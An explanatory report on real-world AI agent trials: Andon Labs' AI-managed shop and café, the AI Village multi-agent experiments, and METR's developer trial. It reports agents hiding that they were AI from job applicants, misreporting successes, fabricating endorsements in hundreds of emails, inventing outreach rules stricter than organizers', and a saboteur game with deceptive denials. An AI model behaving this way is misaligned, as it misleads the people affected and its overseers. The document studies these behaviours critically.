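People handle the legal side. Andon Labs signed the three-year lease at $7,500 a month, obtained the permits and formally employs the staff. If Luna cancels a shift, people handle the pay, according to bzh.life, a Ukrainian site that summarized Bloomberg's reporting. A monitoring system checks Luna's behaviour against its system prompt and alerts Andon Labs when Luna breaks a rule.

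Accounts differ on how much of the store Luna runs. In the Andon Market blog post *On Running a Real Business*, Luna writes that it makes dozens of decisions a day and turns to its "Board" at Andon Labs when a tool breaks or the strategy is unclear. Felix Carson, who works in the shop, told IEEE Spectrum in an interview quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) that it was almost as if he ran the store himself, alongside an AI with a checklist. When Luna tells him to check something in the back, he sometimes ignores it to avoid leaving the sales floor unattended. Luna has also repeatedly mistaken a built-in electrical cover for a loose coaster in photos of the floor and asked him to remove it. Carson nevertheless calls Luna a "decent manager" and praises its flexibility about time off.

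### Hiring and the first weeks

Luna advertised the jobs on Indeed, a recruitment site, and held about 20 interviews of 5 to 15 minutes each over Google Meet with its camera off. It rejected computer science and physics students because they had no retail experience. When one applicant said they couldn't see its face, Luna replied that it was an AI and had no face.

daily.dev's *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF*, a summary of the launch post, reports that Luna withheld the fact that it was an AI when it judged that disclosure would hurt its chances of hiring. Some applicants may therefore have been interviewed without knowing this.

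Luna hired two full-time workers for the opening and had three employees by the summer. According to Success, Luna set women's pay $2 an hour below that of the man it hired. There are too few employees to tell whether sex influenced the offers, but Andon Labs, as the legal employer, would be responsible for an unlawful difference.

Luna managed the building work well. It found painters on the review site Yelp, briefed them by phone, paid them and left a review. It also arranged waste collection and a burglar alarm.

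Most accounts say the shop opened on 1 April, and Luna soon made mistakes. It scheduled too few people for the busy weekend and changed the rota only after talking to the team. It also ordered far too many scented candles, as Bloomberg reported in *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026). A New York Times reporter, quoted in *When an AI agent opens a new store*, found empty front windows, no sign on the facade, and candles "in all shapes, sizes and smells".

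### Late for 17 of 23 shifts

In the summer, Luna recommended dismissing an employee who had arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. The dismissal took place in July, according to The Indian Express' *In a first, AI boss fires human employee in US*, which summarizes TIME's *Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One* (Perrigo, 2026). TIME first reported the dismissal on 14 August, the day Andon Labs published its own account.

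Luna had written rules for this situation. The shop had no basic workplace rules until Andon Labs asked about them, and Luna immediately wrote a full handbook. Under its attendance policy, according to Mint's *First time an AI boss fires a human?*, three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days could lead to a formal written warning, and further lateness to shorter hours or dismissal. The handbook then dropped out of Luna's working memory.

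One employee began arriving late almost every day, and one Sunday, while working alone, opened the shop 68 minutes late. Luna excused each incident. When the employee wrote that they would arrive at 10:45, Luna replied that this was no problem because 10 to 11 was always quiet, and the employee then clocked in at 11:08.

After months of this, a member of Andon Labs' staff told Luna to search its memory for the handbook. Luna found it and proposed a documented verbal warning, reasoning that no earlier formal step was on file. This was milder than the written warning in its own policy. The staff member then told Luna that several conversations about the lateness had already happened offline, and asked it to consider whether the employee was "really the right fit". Luna recommended dismissal only after this exchange. People at Andon Labs reviewed the decision and carried it out.

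Petersson admitted to TIME that this was "a leading question". Headlines about an AI that fired a human leave out that Luna was inclined to keep the employee and that a person steered it towards firing them. Andon Labs replayed the case with seven leading models and reported that most would have done the same. If the replay included the leading question, it may have measured how readily the models follow a suggestion more than how they would manage staff.

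Poor memory explains part of Luna's leniency. Luna reacted quickly to misconduct it could see at once. When security footage showed an employee looking at a phone during a slow hour, it updated the handbook. When the late employee left the shop empty in the middle of a shift, it ordered them to come straight back. Noticing repeated lateness, however, requires keeping count. Poor memory does not explain another incident in July, after the dismissal, when an employee said they would be half an hour late and opened the shop 91 minutes late. Luna, by then running on Claude Fable 5, logged this as "no issue".

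That looks more like the agreeableness towards customers that cost Claudius money at Anthropic, except that Luna showed it to staff. Etailment reports that Luna gave no warning for 27 late arrivals and granted time off generously. Luna was also quick to fill the vacancy. *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* (Barmann, 2026) reports that it recommended a candidate who was possibly underqualified and had missed the first interview appointment.

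A stricter agent would not necessarily be better. Petersson welcomes Luna's friendliness towards its staff but notes that, in tests, more ruthless models made more profit. He told TIME that developers increasingly train models to pursue goals, and that people might not want to live in a future where such models can fire them.

### What the shop earned and spent

Luna forecast a profit within three months. Its founders thought this unlikely, and the published figures, most of them second-hand, show that they were right.

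NBC Palm Springs' *AI may be in charge but its performance review says needs improvement* (2026) put the shop's losses at roughly $62,000 in early August. Eight days later, TIME reported that the shop still had $61,186, so the broadcaster probably mistook the remaining money for the loss. The latest figure, $26,247.21, comes from a photograph in KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)*, a podcast page of 2 December. The amount appears on a screen in the shop with no explanation of what it represents.

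| Date in 2026 | Reported by | Figures for Andon Market |
|---|---|---|
| 23 April | Bloomberg, via bzh.life | Loss of about $13,000; Luna estimates that it needs about $500 a day to break even |
| 6 August | NBC Palm Springs | "Losses" of roughly $62,000, probably the remaining balance |
| 14 August | TIME, via The Indian Express | Balance of $61,186 |
| Mid-September | SFGate, via Slashdot | Balance of $60,000; revenue far below the cost of running the AI |
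| 15 September | etailment, from t3n and Spiegel | Revenue of about $20,000; AI costs of about $20,000; balance just over $60,000 |
| 2 December | KQED | $26,247.21 on a screen, unlabelled |

The September reports differ on whether the shop's revenue roughly matched the AI bill or fell far short of it. By the higher figure, the shop took in about $130 a day over five months, around a quarter of what Luna said it needed.

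The balance fell by about $40,000, but the loss was almost certainly larger. Five months' rent came to $37,500 and the AI bill to about $20,000, so after $20,000 in revenue, these two costs alone would account for $37,500 of the fall. That would leave only about $2,500 for the stock, the painters and five months' wages for at least two people. At an illustrative $20 an hour, one attendant working eight-hour shifts would cost about $24,000 over that time. The displayed balance must therefore leave out some costs, most likely the AI bill and the wages, because Andon Labs pays Anthropic for the AI and is the legal employer of the staff.

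If the December amount is the balance, the shop lost about $34,000 in eleven weeks, far faster than before. If it is total revenue, the shop took in about $80 a day over those weeks, a slowdown but closer to the earlier pace. Revenue seems more likely, because SFGate's reporter saw monitors in the shop that displayed its sales to the exact dollar. Neither reading would mean the shop was close to covering its rent.

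### The café in Stockholm

Andon Labs opened the café in mid-April under an agent called Mona, which runs on a Google model, Gemini 3.1 Pro according to Qahwa World's *Sweden Experiments With a Café Run by an AI Manager*. In a post excerpted in *Andon Labs deploys AI agent to autonomously run a café in Stockholm*, Petersson wrote that the company wanted to repeat the experiment 9,000 kilometres away and "add European bureaucracy". The company signed the lease and supplied the starting money. Mona handled the set-up, and baristas make and serve the coffee.

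Fortune (2026) reports that when the café needed a barista, Mona posted the job, screened applications, interviewed candidates by phone and made offers. The café also passed a Swedish labour inspection. One barista gave a more mixed account in *Can AI chatbot Mona run a coffee shop?*, an AFP report carried by Nova News. He got the job after a 30-minute interview and considers the pay good, but he said Mona messages him at all hours of the night, forgets his holiday requests and regularly asks him to pay for purchases with his own money. Hanna Petersson, of Andon Labs' technical staff, said the company would have stepped in if Mona had set a poor salary.

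Mona's purchasing errors became the best-known part of the trial. Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, relays several from Andon Labs' account. In the first week, Mona ordered 120 eggs, although the café has no stove. When the staff objected, it suggested using the high-speed oven, and they explained that the eggs would probably explode. It also ordered 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for the fresh sandwiches because fresh tomatoes kept spoiling. The baristas displayed its odder purchases to customers on a shelf they named the "Hall of Shame".

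Reports on the café's trade seem to conflict. AFP described 50 to 80 curious customers a day. An Andon Labs announcement, listed in Distill Intelligence's *Latest Andon Labs News & Updates*, mentions 44,000 kronor in sales, several business deals and events for AI agents. But a visitor quoted in Business Today's *Meet Mona the AI running a real cafe in Stockholm* (2026) found the place quiet. He also walked past the poorly marked entrance twice and emailed Mona about it, but got no answer. In May the Associated Press reported in Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* that the café had made more than $5,700 in sales and had less than $5,000 of its budget left. TBS Graduates' *AI manages Swedish café while humans still brew the coffee* puts the original budget at over $21,000.

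The sales and customer figures are compatible. Sales of $5,700 in about three weeks come to roughly $270 a day, or between $3 and $6 for each of the 50 to 80 daily customers, which is about the price of a coffee or a pastry. A café with a steady stream of customers making such small purchases can look successful without covering the cost of its staff, rent and ingredients.

The falling balance does not prove that the café was failing either, because much of the roughly $22,000 it had spent by then, including money it took in, went on setup. Furniture is a one-time expense, so the first three weeks are a poor guide to a normal month. Judging the business would require its running costs and several more months of sales figures, which Andon Labs does not seem to have published. Mona also accepted a loss on one event in exchange for exposure. Whether that was a mistake depends on how many customers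 came back, which nobody has reported.

### Bad management or a bad business

*AI Manager Fires Human Employee in San Francisco Store* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor, blames Luna's decisions for significant financial harm to the shop. The entry carries a notice that it does not represent the OECD's official views. Petersson also told TIME that Luna's management approach and business decisions had contributed to the losses. The published numbers allow a rough test of both claims.

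Lateness cost the shop very little. If it takes $130 in an eight-hour day, each hour closed loses about $16 in sales. Even if all 17 late arrivals had kept it closed for an hour, the total would be under $300. Luna's remark that the shop was not missing much was therefore a fair estimate, though it was poor discipline. The calculation leaves out customers who may stop coming permanently because the opening hours are unreliable.

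Luna's choice of goods probably did more damage. SFGate's reporter described the stock as a hodgepodge of novelty gifts. The shop's location has good foot traffic, but the reporter was the only customer there on a sunny weekday afternoon. Luna charges $48 for a history of the atomic bomb that normally sells for $25. An employee told reporters that many of the products come from Amazon. A shop that buys from a retailer has to charge more than that retailer to make a profit, which may explain some of the high prices. Claudius charged too little because it didn't check its costs, but as Luna's prices show, charging more is not enough to make an agent good at pricing.

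Still, better stock alone would not have made the shop profitable. Its revenue was only about half the rent of $250 a day. One attendant at $160 a day and the AI at about $130 brought the daily total to about $540, before the cost of goods. If goods cost half their shelf price, the shop would need sales of about $1,080 a day to break even, more than eight times what it took, and a human manager who tripled sales would still lose money.

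Replacing Luna with a person would not save much either. The AI bill comes to about $4,000 a month, and a full-time shop manager in San Francisco would probably cost more. But a manager who worked at the till could also have done Carson's job, which Luna can't do.

Andon Labs also made some of the decisions that hurt the business. It chose the premises and accepted the rent before Luna had anything to sell. SFGate's reporter was not allowed to buy a drink from Carson and had to order it by telephone from Luna, which first misheard the brand name "Olipop" as "lollipops". The company's publicity helped the shop, because many people came to see the AI. A shop with the same goods and no famous manager might have sold even less. Novelty also affects the café, whose customers AFP described as curious.

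The trials therefore give better evidence about how the agents behave than about whether they can run a business profitably. Mistakes such as having 120 eggs but no stove, or Luna losing a handbook it had written, are clear without a human-run shop for comparison, but judging profit requires one. Andon Labs could get closer to an answer by giving an experienced shopkeeper the same premises, budget and publicity for five months.

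### Suppliers, police and job applicants

Willison objects that the experiments take up the time of people who never agreed to take part, an objection that applies even if the businesses eventually succeed. Suppliers have to deal with mistaken orders. Police in Sweden, who handle permits for the use of public space, may have to read an agent's paperwork. About 18 of the roughly 20 people Luna interviewed gave up their time without getting a job, and some did not know that an AI was assessing them.

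Andon Labs' safeguards mainly protect employees. Its workers have guaranteed pay, fair wages and full legal protection. In its launch post, the company promises that nobody's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone, though it adds "for now". It also says it would overrule an illegal or unethical decision. Etailment, citing Spiegel, reports that the company has had to intervene several times because Luna did not reliably follow labour law unless the employees themselves watched for violations. The company can correct a breach only if someone notices it, and employees who don't know their rights may not report one.

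Andon Labs runs the trials because it expects such businesses to come anyway. Key4biz's *Andon Market* quotes the company as preferring to be among those who monitor every interaction. It had already written in its 2025 safety report that it wanted to expose safety problems before they could cause widespread harm. This reasoning has some merit, since the lost handbook and the undisclosed interviews became public because Andon Labs published them, and a company using an agent to save money would have had good reason to keep quiet. Barmann sees no clear purpose in the shop except marketing for the startup, but concedes that it may be a preview of real businesses.

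Even if the research is worthwhile, it does not justify every harm to outsiders. A bad order is a normal risk of trade, and suppliers are at least paid for what they deliver. But an applicant who is not told about the AI loses the chance to decline. Andon Labs could easily have prevented this by requiring Luna to identify itself as an AI in every job advert and at the start of every interview. Some candidates might have dropped out, but a trial of AI employers ought to find out how many people refuse to work for one.

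More people could soon be affected. In September 2026 Andon Labs announced Pion, a version of its platform that lets other people hand a business over to agents with access to email, phone and banking. Pion is a research preview with a waiting list, and the company hopes it will allow many more real-world experiments than it could run itself. The guarantees for staff in San Francisco depend on Andon Labs being their employer, so anyone who hires people through Pion would have to provide their own guarantees.

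## The AI Village: a group of agents with open-ended goals

The AI Village puts agents from rival developers into a shared chat and gives them a new goal every week or few weeks, such as raising money for charity or getting a park cleaned. Anyone can watch them work. Like Andon Labs' shops, the Village is a deployment study, but Andon Labs gives each of its agents one business to run.

### How the Village works

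AI Digest, a project of the nonprofit Sage, runs the Village. Hindustan Times' *Bot on earth?* describes Sage as based in the UK. The idea came from Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who forecasts AI progress. He proposed giving 100 agents a computer each, letting each pursue its own goal, and streaming the result. AI Digest tried the format in April 2025 with four agents that shared a single goal, according to Shoshannah Tekofsky's *Season 1 Recap*.

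Each agent has its own computer with internet access, and a Google account for email and documents. Adam Binksmith explains in *How the AI Village works* that before each action the agent sees its notes, the latest events in the chat and a screenshot of its computer. After 40 actions, the software prompts the agent to write down what it wants to remember, and the agent starts a new session with the expanded notes. When the notes grow too long, the agent has to condense them. Some agents have permanently stopped tweeting because they forgot they had a Twitter account.

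The organizers set a goal by posting a message in the chat, though in some weeks the agents choose their own goals. By June 2026 the organizers usually posted the goal on Mondays and sent one to four more messages during the week. Computing and infrastructure cost about $10,000 a month at that time.

| | Spring 2025 | End of 2025 | June 2026 | Late summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | 4 | 11 | More than 15 | 27, plus 11 in a side Village |
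| Hours per weekday | 2 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Viewers can write in the chat | Yes | No | No | Only in the side Village |

The organizers closed the chat to viewers in the summer of 2025 because newer agents could act without help, and the organizers wanted to see what those agents would do alone. They also tightened the rules on contacting strangers. In the first months the agents could write to anyone, but after they sent a wave of misleading emails that autumn, the organizers told them to stop sending unsolicited messages. Since April 2026 an agent has had to submit the recipient and the text for approval, and the organizers approve a message only if it offers the recipient substantial value.

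### The first fundraiser

The first goal was to choose a charity and raise as much money as possible for it. The four agents ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and o1. They chose Helen Keller International, which provides vitamin A supplements, and later added the Malaria Consortium for donors in the EU. They raised $1,481 for the first charity and $503 for the second. The organizers usually round the total of $1,984 to $2,000. Tekofsky says the campaign lasted 30 days and AI Digest says 38, probably because AI Digest's timeline counts weekends.

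Claude 3.7 Sonnet did most of the useful work. It set up the donation page, opened a Twitter account, sent a press release and held a question-and-answer session. Its most popular posts were a parody in which mosquito executives panic about donations to fight malaria.

The other agents contributed much less. o1 was supposed to promote the campaign on Reddit, but Reddit suspended it for being a bot. Its replacement, o3, made images. GPT-4o kept pausing itself for reasons the organizers never discovered. They replaced it with GPT-4.1, which filed incorrect reports on the other agents' work and wrote documents that nobody used, until the organizers asked it to pause as well. Claude 3.5 Sonnet attempted the same tasks as its successor and did them worse. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which took its place, found a way to share an image through the file-sharing service LimeWire after all the agents had failed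 to use Google Drive.

Ordinary software took up a great deal of the agents' time. Several agents typed the subject of an email into the address field. Colleagues who tried to open files the agents had shared on Google Drive got "Page Not Found" errors. Claude 3.7 Sonnet drafted a message to thank the donors and made up an email address, and a person had to explain that debugging would not make the address work. The agents also wrote so many plans and progress trackers that the organizers urged them to do something else.

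Viewers both helped and distracted the agents. People in the chat pointed out mistakes, but they also got the agents to play Wordle, watch cat videos and write maths exercises in Spanish. Viewers' largest contribution was money. Tekofsky (2026) later explained in *More capable AI, less money raised* that viewers were the main source of donations.

### The 2026 repeat

For the Village's first anniversary, in April 2026, a group of newer agents ran a second campaign, this time for Doctors Without Borders. The group included GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They raised $510, about a quarter of the 2025 total, from 17 donors who gave an average of $30 each.

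For a while the agents thought they had already beaten the first year's total, because they had mistaken the $232 on one agent's page for the whole amount. Binksmith corrected them on 14 April, when they had raised about $300. This detail comes from AI Digest's timeline, where a Claude model writes the summaries and each one carries a warning about possible inaccuracies.

The agents' output was far better than a year earlier. They built a 29-page campaign site, a trivia game and a memory game about medical supplies, and produced two videos. In 2025, sharing a single banner image had been an achievement. GPT-5.4 didn't go idle as GPT-4o had, or get stuck in loops like GPT-4.1, but it did a new kind of busywork, repeatedly searching the Village's history.

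Tekofsky gives two main reasons for the lower total. Fewer people followed the campaign, partly because they could no longer join the chat. The novelty had also worn off, since many people now use agents at work. The new rule on outreach probably reduced donations as well, because approvals were slow and a bug lost the requests the agents made on the tool's first day.

These reasons are plausible, but the agents also campaigned badly. They aimed most of their promotion at other AI agents, which were unlikely to donate. On ClawPrint, a small blogging platform for agents, Claude Opus wrote 187,270 of the 187,460 comments. GPT-5.4 gained barely ten followers on Twitter, where Claude 3.7 Sonnet had attracted hundreds.

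Christine Kozobarich, an outside observer who follows the Village's daily runs, identifies another mistake in *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*. She writes that the agents worried people would not trust a campaign run by AI, and put more effort into proving that the donation links were genuine than into finding donors. She accepts that the outreach rules made donors hard to find.

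Closing the chat did not end human help either. One viewer, known as Minuteandone, told GPT-5.4 that it could open a YouTube channel, which it had assumed was impossible. Minuteandone also found broken links, suggested making a game, and objected that the site's automatic thank-you letters were misleading.

The money raised therefore depended on the size and interest of the audience as well as the agents' skill. The 2026 agents raised roughly a quarter as much as their predecessors. Equally skilled agents would have had the same drop if half as many people had seen the appeal and each had been half as likely to give. The 2026 agents could even have been better fundraisers. To find out, AI Digest would have to run old and new models in the same month, with separate donation pages and the same access to the public.

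The Village's other results with the public have the same weakness. Tekofsky reports in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* that the agents' merchandise stores made about $200 in sales and their most popular newsletter had 98 subscribers, but notes that the customers and readers were often the Village's viewers. People who had never heard of the project might have been less willing to buy.

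### A story in a park, an experiment and a clean-up

In May 2025 the agents chose to write an interactive story and celebrate it with 100 people in person. According to AI Village's *The Story of the World’s First AI-Organized Event*, 23 people came to Dolores Park in San Francisco on 18 June. AI Digest's timeline puts attendance at about 25.

The agents wrote the story, built the website and sign-up form, and promoted the event, but they could not find a venue. In 26 days they sent eight emails to venues, and one negotiation ended when they learned that the room cost $7,500. They had no money, because o3 had made up the budget. The organizers finally told them to give up the search and pick a park, and also supplied someone to film the event. Larissa Schiavo, a volunteer who answered Claude 3.7 Sonnet's tweet, read the story aloud while the audience voted on the plot.

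That September the agents designed an experiment on how an AI's personality affects people's trust in it. They recruited 39 of the 126 participants they needed. AI Digest reports that they then discovered they had never built the conditions they meant to compare, so even a full sample could not have answered their question. The organizers had to step in to keep them from misleading participants about payment and ethics approval.

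In February 2026 the agents had a week to adopt a park and get it cleaned. According to AI Digest's *Adopt a park and get it cleaned!*, they started sensibly, using public complaint data to choose Devoe Park in the Bronx, which had 260 complaints about litter, and Mission Dolores Park in San Francisco. They then spent hours failing to make a working Google Form. Their formal requests for human helpers got no replies.

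People who found the project online did more for it. One of them, Alice, promoted it on Tumblr and organized a group of four for the Bronx. She also carried out the project's first documented clean-up, in a Philadelphia park, on her own initiative. At least one volunteer signed up because of an article the agents had written about why parks stay dirty.

The day before the working week ended, Gemini 3 Pro noticed that the instructions for Devoe Park gave the address of a different park three miles away, and the agents corrected dozens of files. They finished the week with ten sign-ups for the Bronx and three for San Francisco, where they postponed the event because the city wanted three to four weeks' notice. The summary ends before the Bronx clean-up, which was planned for that Saturday, so the 13 sign-ups measure interest rather than attendance.

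The clean-up was a better test of the agents' persuasiveness than the fundraiser, because one of their articles brought in a volunteer. It also showed that agents fast enough to fill dozens of pages in a few days can put the same wrong address on all of them.

### Recurring failures, and which ones faded

Tekofsky's review of 2025 covers 16 goals and 19 models. Many of the failures it describes began with a misclick. Gemini 2.5 Pro spent most of two weeks unable to list a product in its merchandise store because it kept pressing the wrong buttons, and it blamed the problem on faults in the software. During a week of debates, the agents found that they could not reproduce 48% of the bugs they had reported. Tekofsky notes that agents would probably do better on work that needs only text commands.

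The agents also reported successes that had not happened. Claude Opus 4 claimed to have completed more than 50 tests that the agents had designed for themselves, but it had done only a fraction of them. *What Do We Tell the Humans?* (Tekofsky) reports that Claude Opus 4.1 claimed to be winning at Mahjong when it had not matched a single pair of tiles.

It is harder to establish whether the agents meant to deceive anyone. As of November 2025, Tekofsky had not noticed any case in which an agent stated an intention to lie and then lied. The organizers then went through 109,000 summaries of the agents' reasoning and found 64 cases in which an agent planned to fabricate something and did so, for example by reporting a fake web address. This tiny share is a poor guide to how often the agents' statements were false, because most of the known falsehoods came with no stated plan.

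Agents also duplicated each other's work. In the first fundraiser, several kept their own tallies of the same donations. In a few trials, AI Digest gave a Village goal to a single agent, and it was usually about as effective as the whole group. Sharing information did help in a contest to complete as many online games as possible. Agents announced which games they were beating, others copied them, and the copiers scored higher than they would have alone. When the organizers repeated the contest without a shared chat, the agents stuck with the first game they found.

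Some of these failures soon became less common in newer models. o3 regularly dropped its assigned goal to work on spreadsheets, and invented resources such as a phone. GPT-5.2 had done neither by the end of the year. Gemini 2.5 Pro often despaired and gave up, whereas Gemini 3 Pro kept going after setbacks. Claude Opus 4.5 worked at about twice the pace of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It completed 15 matches in a chess tournament and 18 exhibits for a virtual museum, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed 8 of each.

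Better software around the models probably would not have changed these results much. Binksmith reports that AI Digest ran a second copy of Claude Opus 4.5 for four months in a scaffold based on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and noticed no major difference in competence. This was an informal judgment, and a scaffold designed for one task could still do better.

Other weaknesses lasted. The review found that even the agents of late 2025 often became less effective once they had done the most obvious tasks. In 2026, agents still built elaborate systems for simple jobs, as the clean-up and the second fundraiser showed. Some newer models are instead too cautious about contacting people. According to the AI Village blog, agents running on GPT-5.6 made up rules against contacting people that were stricter than the organizers' own, and one did so while its assigned goal was outreach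 to other AI agents.

### How one agent's error becomes everyone's

The clearest example comes from the preparations for Dolores Park. o3 referred to a nonexistent mailing list of 93 people and told Claude 3.7 Sonnet to look it up. Sonnet took this as an instruction to create a file and made an empty one with "Mailing-List-Export-93" in its name. All four agents then searched for the missing contacts for four days, or about eight hours of running time, although viewers repeatedly told them the list had never existed. Claude Opus 4 tried to rebuild it from its own mailbox and ended up with the addresses of the other agents and the help desk.

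A worse case followed in the autumn, when the agents' goal was to reduce global poverty. They built a website that checks whether people qualify for benefits, and emailed charities about it. Only Heifer International answered, and it turned down both agents that had written to it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 told the others that Heifer had declined but had also "validated" the tool. The agents exaggerated this claim in later emails, until Claude Opus 4.1 wrote that Heifer was deploying the tool globally. Opus had received its own rejection from Heifer, and its notes contained both that rejection and the supposed endorsement.

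While working on this goal and the next, which was to promote a puzzle game, the Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails, most containing false claims. Only a few dozen reached anyone, because the agents had invented most of the addresses. More competent agents making the same false claims would have misled far more people. The agents made up users and testimonials for the puzzle game without a misleading report from another agent, so errors passed between agents explain only some of the false claims.

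Kozobarich attributes such episodes to the agents' notes and to their trust in claims that other agents repeat. When an agent shortens its notes, it tends to keep a conclusion and drop the doubts about it. Another agent then treats the conclusion as settled and records it too, and several matching records look like independent evidence although they all come from one mistake. In one case, the agents searched for a document they had imagined, and when people told them it did not exist, the agents thought the people were trying to deceive them.

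In Project Vend, the two agents that talked all night ran on the same model and shared its blind spots. The Village combines models from several developers, and errors still spread between agents, so mixing models is not enough to prevent that spread.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the hostile computer

Gemini 2.5 Pro's belief that its computer was faulty also affected the other agents. *The Drama and Dysfunction of Gemini 2.5 and 3 Pro* describes a week in which Gemini 2.5 Pro led the group in documenting 26 supposed bugs. The Claude agents gradually stopped trusting what they saw on their screens and gave up on tasks they could have done. When Binksmith explained that most of the bugs were the agents' own mistakes, Gemini 3 Pro asked for a human volunteer to check. The volunteer could not reproduce the bugs, and Gemini 3 Pro then wrote in its notes that it had disproved them itself.

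Kozobarich and Horwitz have no ties to the project. They base their account on many hours of watching and say it is not rigorous. They also suspect that the reasoning visible to viewers is another model's summary of Gemini's thoughts, which would make it poor evidence of what the agent believed.

By June 2026, Gemini 2.5 Pro had concluded that an intelligent adversary was operating through its computer, and the organizers asked the other agents to help. AI Village's *Saving Gemini* reports that the agents talked Gemini out of this belief in nine minutes and stopped it from dismantling its firewall. According to AI Digest's *Help Gemini 2.5 Pro!* (2026), Gemini also ran basic network checks that contradicted its theory. A week later, the correction was still in its notes, and it began accepting goals again. But it was no better at achieving them, and it went back to blaming bugs.

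The group corrected Gemini's false belief this time. It is unclear whether the network checks or the other agents' unanimous opinion persuaded Gemini. The difference matters because an agent that gives in to a majority will also do so when the majority is wrong.

A later guest post on AI Digest's site treats the agent's history as a case study of how misalignment (behaviour that a model's developers did not intend) can build up over time. According to the AI Village blog's summary, the post concludes that despair pushed the model into misalignment. The Village runs only one copy of each model, and one agent's history cannot show how likely this is. According to Tekofsky's review, Gemini's early misclicks may have filled its notes with reports of faults, which led it to expect more. Starting several fresh copies with empty notes would show whether the model tends to develop this belief or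 whether this copy developed it because of its early misclicks.

### The egg game

In early 2026 the organizers tested deception more directly. Tekofsky's *Can Agents Fool Each Other?* describes a game in which 12 agents had to build a role-playing video game together. Each morning every agent secretly rolled a die, and any agent that rolled a one became a saboteur for the day. A saboteur had to slip a reference to an egg into the video game without being noticed. The others could call up to four meetings a day and vote out a suspect.

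Only Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded, each on its second attempt. The agents had built filters to search new code for words related to eggs, so Opus 4.6 drew an egg out of shapes. Four other agents failed. Claude Haiku 4.5 announced its plan in the group chat. Claude Sonnet 4.6 at first refused to be a saboteur, partly because it might be voted out and miss work on the video game, but it accepted when it got the role again.

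These results do not rank the models by their skill at deception. Each agent had a one-in-six chance of becoming a saboteur on a given day, so over five days, for example, it would have a 40% chance of never getting the role. Gemini 3.1 and GPT-5.2 were never picked. The two winners had also learned from their own and other agents' earlier failures, while an agent picked only once could not try again.

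The game gives better evidence about how the agents judged each other. GPT-5 was never a saboteur, but technical problems had kept it quiet, which made the others suspicious. DeepSeek-V3.2 claimed to find a hidden "egg" pattern in the spacing of GPT-5's code, and the group voted GPT-5 out unanimously.

Sonnet 4.5 fared better, although it was guilty. Kozobarich recounts that it mentioned in a routine update that it was a saboteur, then denied having said so. Opus 4.6 produced logs showing when it had sent the message, but Sonnet insisted that the others were confusing its private notes with the chat. Some of them could not find the message, and the agent that had first noticed the confession apologized for spreading unverified information.

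The agents could be just as stubborn with the organizers. They voted out an agent running in the Claude Code scaffold after it had a technical failure. The next day an organizer confirmed that the failure had been real. The agents acknowledged this but did not reverse the vote, and one wrote in its notes that the expelled agent had falsely claimed to have technical problems.

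## METR's 2025 randomized trial of experienced open-source developers

METR's 2025 trial tested people using AI, unlike the shops, the café and the AI Village, where agents worked on their own. Experienced programmers did their usual work, with AI tools on some tasks and without them on others, and METR compared the times. The developers mostly used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which also ran Anthropic's first office shop. The tools date from February to June 2025, so the results describe an early stage of AI-assisted programming.

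*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) found that tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI, but the developers believed that AI had made them faster.

### How the trial worked

METR recruited regular contributors to large open-source projects through its own contacts, programming forums and GitHub. Of the 51 developers who filled out a first survey, 16 appear in the results. On average, these 16 had worked on their project for five years and made 1,500 changes to it. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and included scikit-learn, a widely used machine-learning library, and GHC, a compiler for the programming language Haskell.

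Each developer listed real work they wanted to do, such as bugs to fix or features to add. METR asked them to break anything longer than two hours into smaller tasks. For every task, the developer predicted how long it would take with AI and without it. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI for that task.

One task came from stdlib, a JavaScript library for scientific computing. A function that splits text into sentences counted the extra exclamation marks in "HAPPY BIRTHDAY!!!" as separate sentences. The developer expected to fix this in an hour without AI, or in 45 minutes with it. The trial randomly assigned the task to be done without AI, and the developer fixed it in 24 minutes.

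The developers defined each task before it was randomly assigned to a condition, so they could not pick easier tasks for one condition. This also meant that AI could not make them look more productive by splitting the same work into more pieces.

On AI tasks, the developers could use any AI tools they liked, or none if they thought AI wouldn't help. METR gave most of them subscriptions to Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, and trained them to use it in a 30-minute call. Cursor includes an agent that can search and edit files and run commands, but the developer instructs it and decides which changes to keep. On the other tasks, METR banned generative AI but allowed search engines.

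The developers submitted finished work as a pull request, a proposed change that another contributor usually reviews before it becomes part of the project. They recorded their screens and noted their active working time before and after the review. METR paid them $150 an hour and avoided bonuses for finished tasks, which could have led them to split tasks up or lower their standards. The developers completed 136 tasks with AI and 110 without, averaging two hours each.

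### Why the raw gap is 34% and the estimate 19%

METR measured the change in completion time:

S = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1

A positive figure means AI made the work slower. If tasks average 120 minutes with AI and 100 without it, S is 0.2, or +20%.

The formula gives +34% when applied directly to the recorded times. But the coin flips put slightly harder tasks in the AI group. Before the flips, the developers had predicted that those tasks would take an average of 116 minutes without AI, compared with 106 minutes for the other tasks. A difference of that size can easily arise by chance, but it makes AI look worse than it was.

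Becker and colleagues corrected for this with a regression, which compares AI and no-AI tasks of similar predicted difficulty:

log T = α + β · AI + δ · log F + ε

T is the time a task took, and F is the developer's forecast of the time it would take without AI. The variable AI is 1 if METR allowed AI on the task and 0 otherwise, and ε is the variation the model doesn't explain. For two tasks with the same forecast, β is the expected difference in log time between the one with AI and the one without. The proportional change in completion time is e^β − 1, so a 19% slowdown corresponds to a β of about 0.17.

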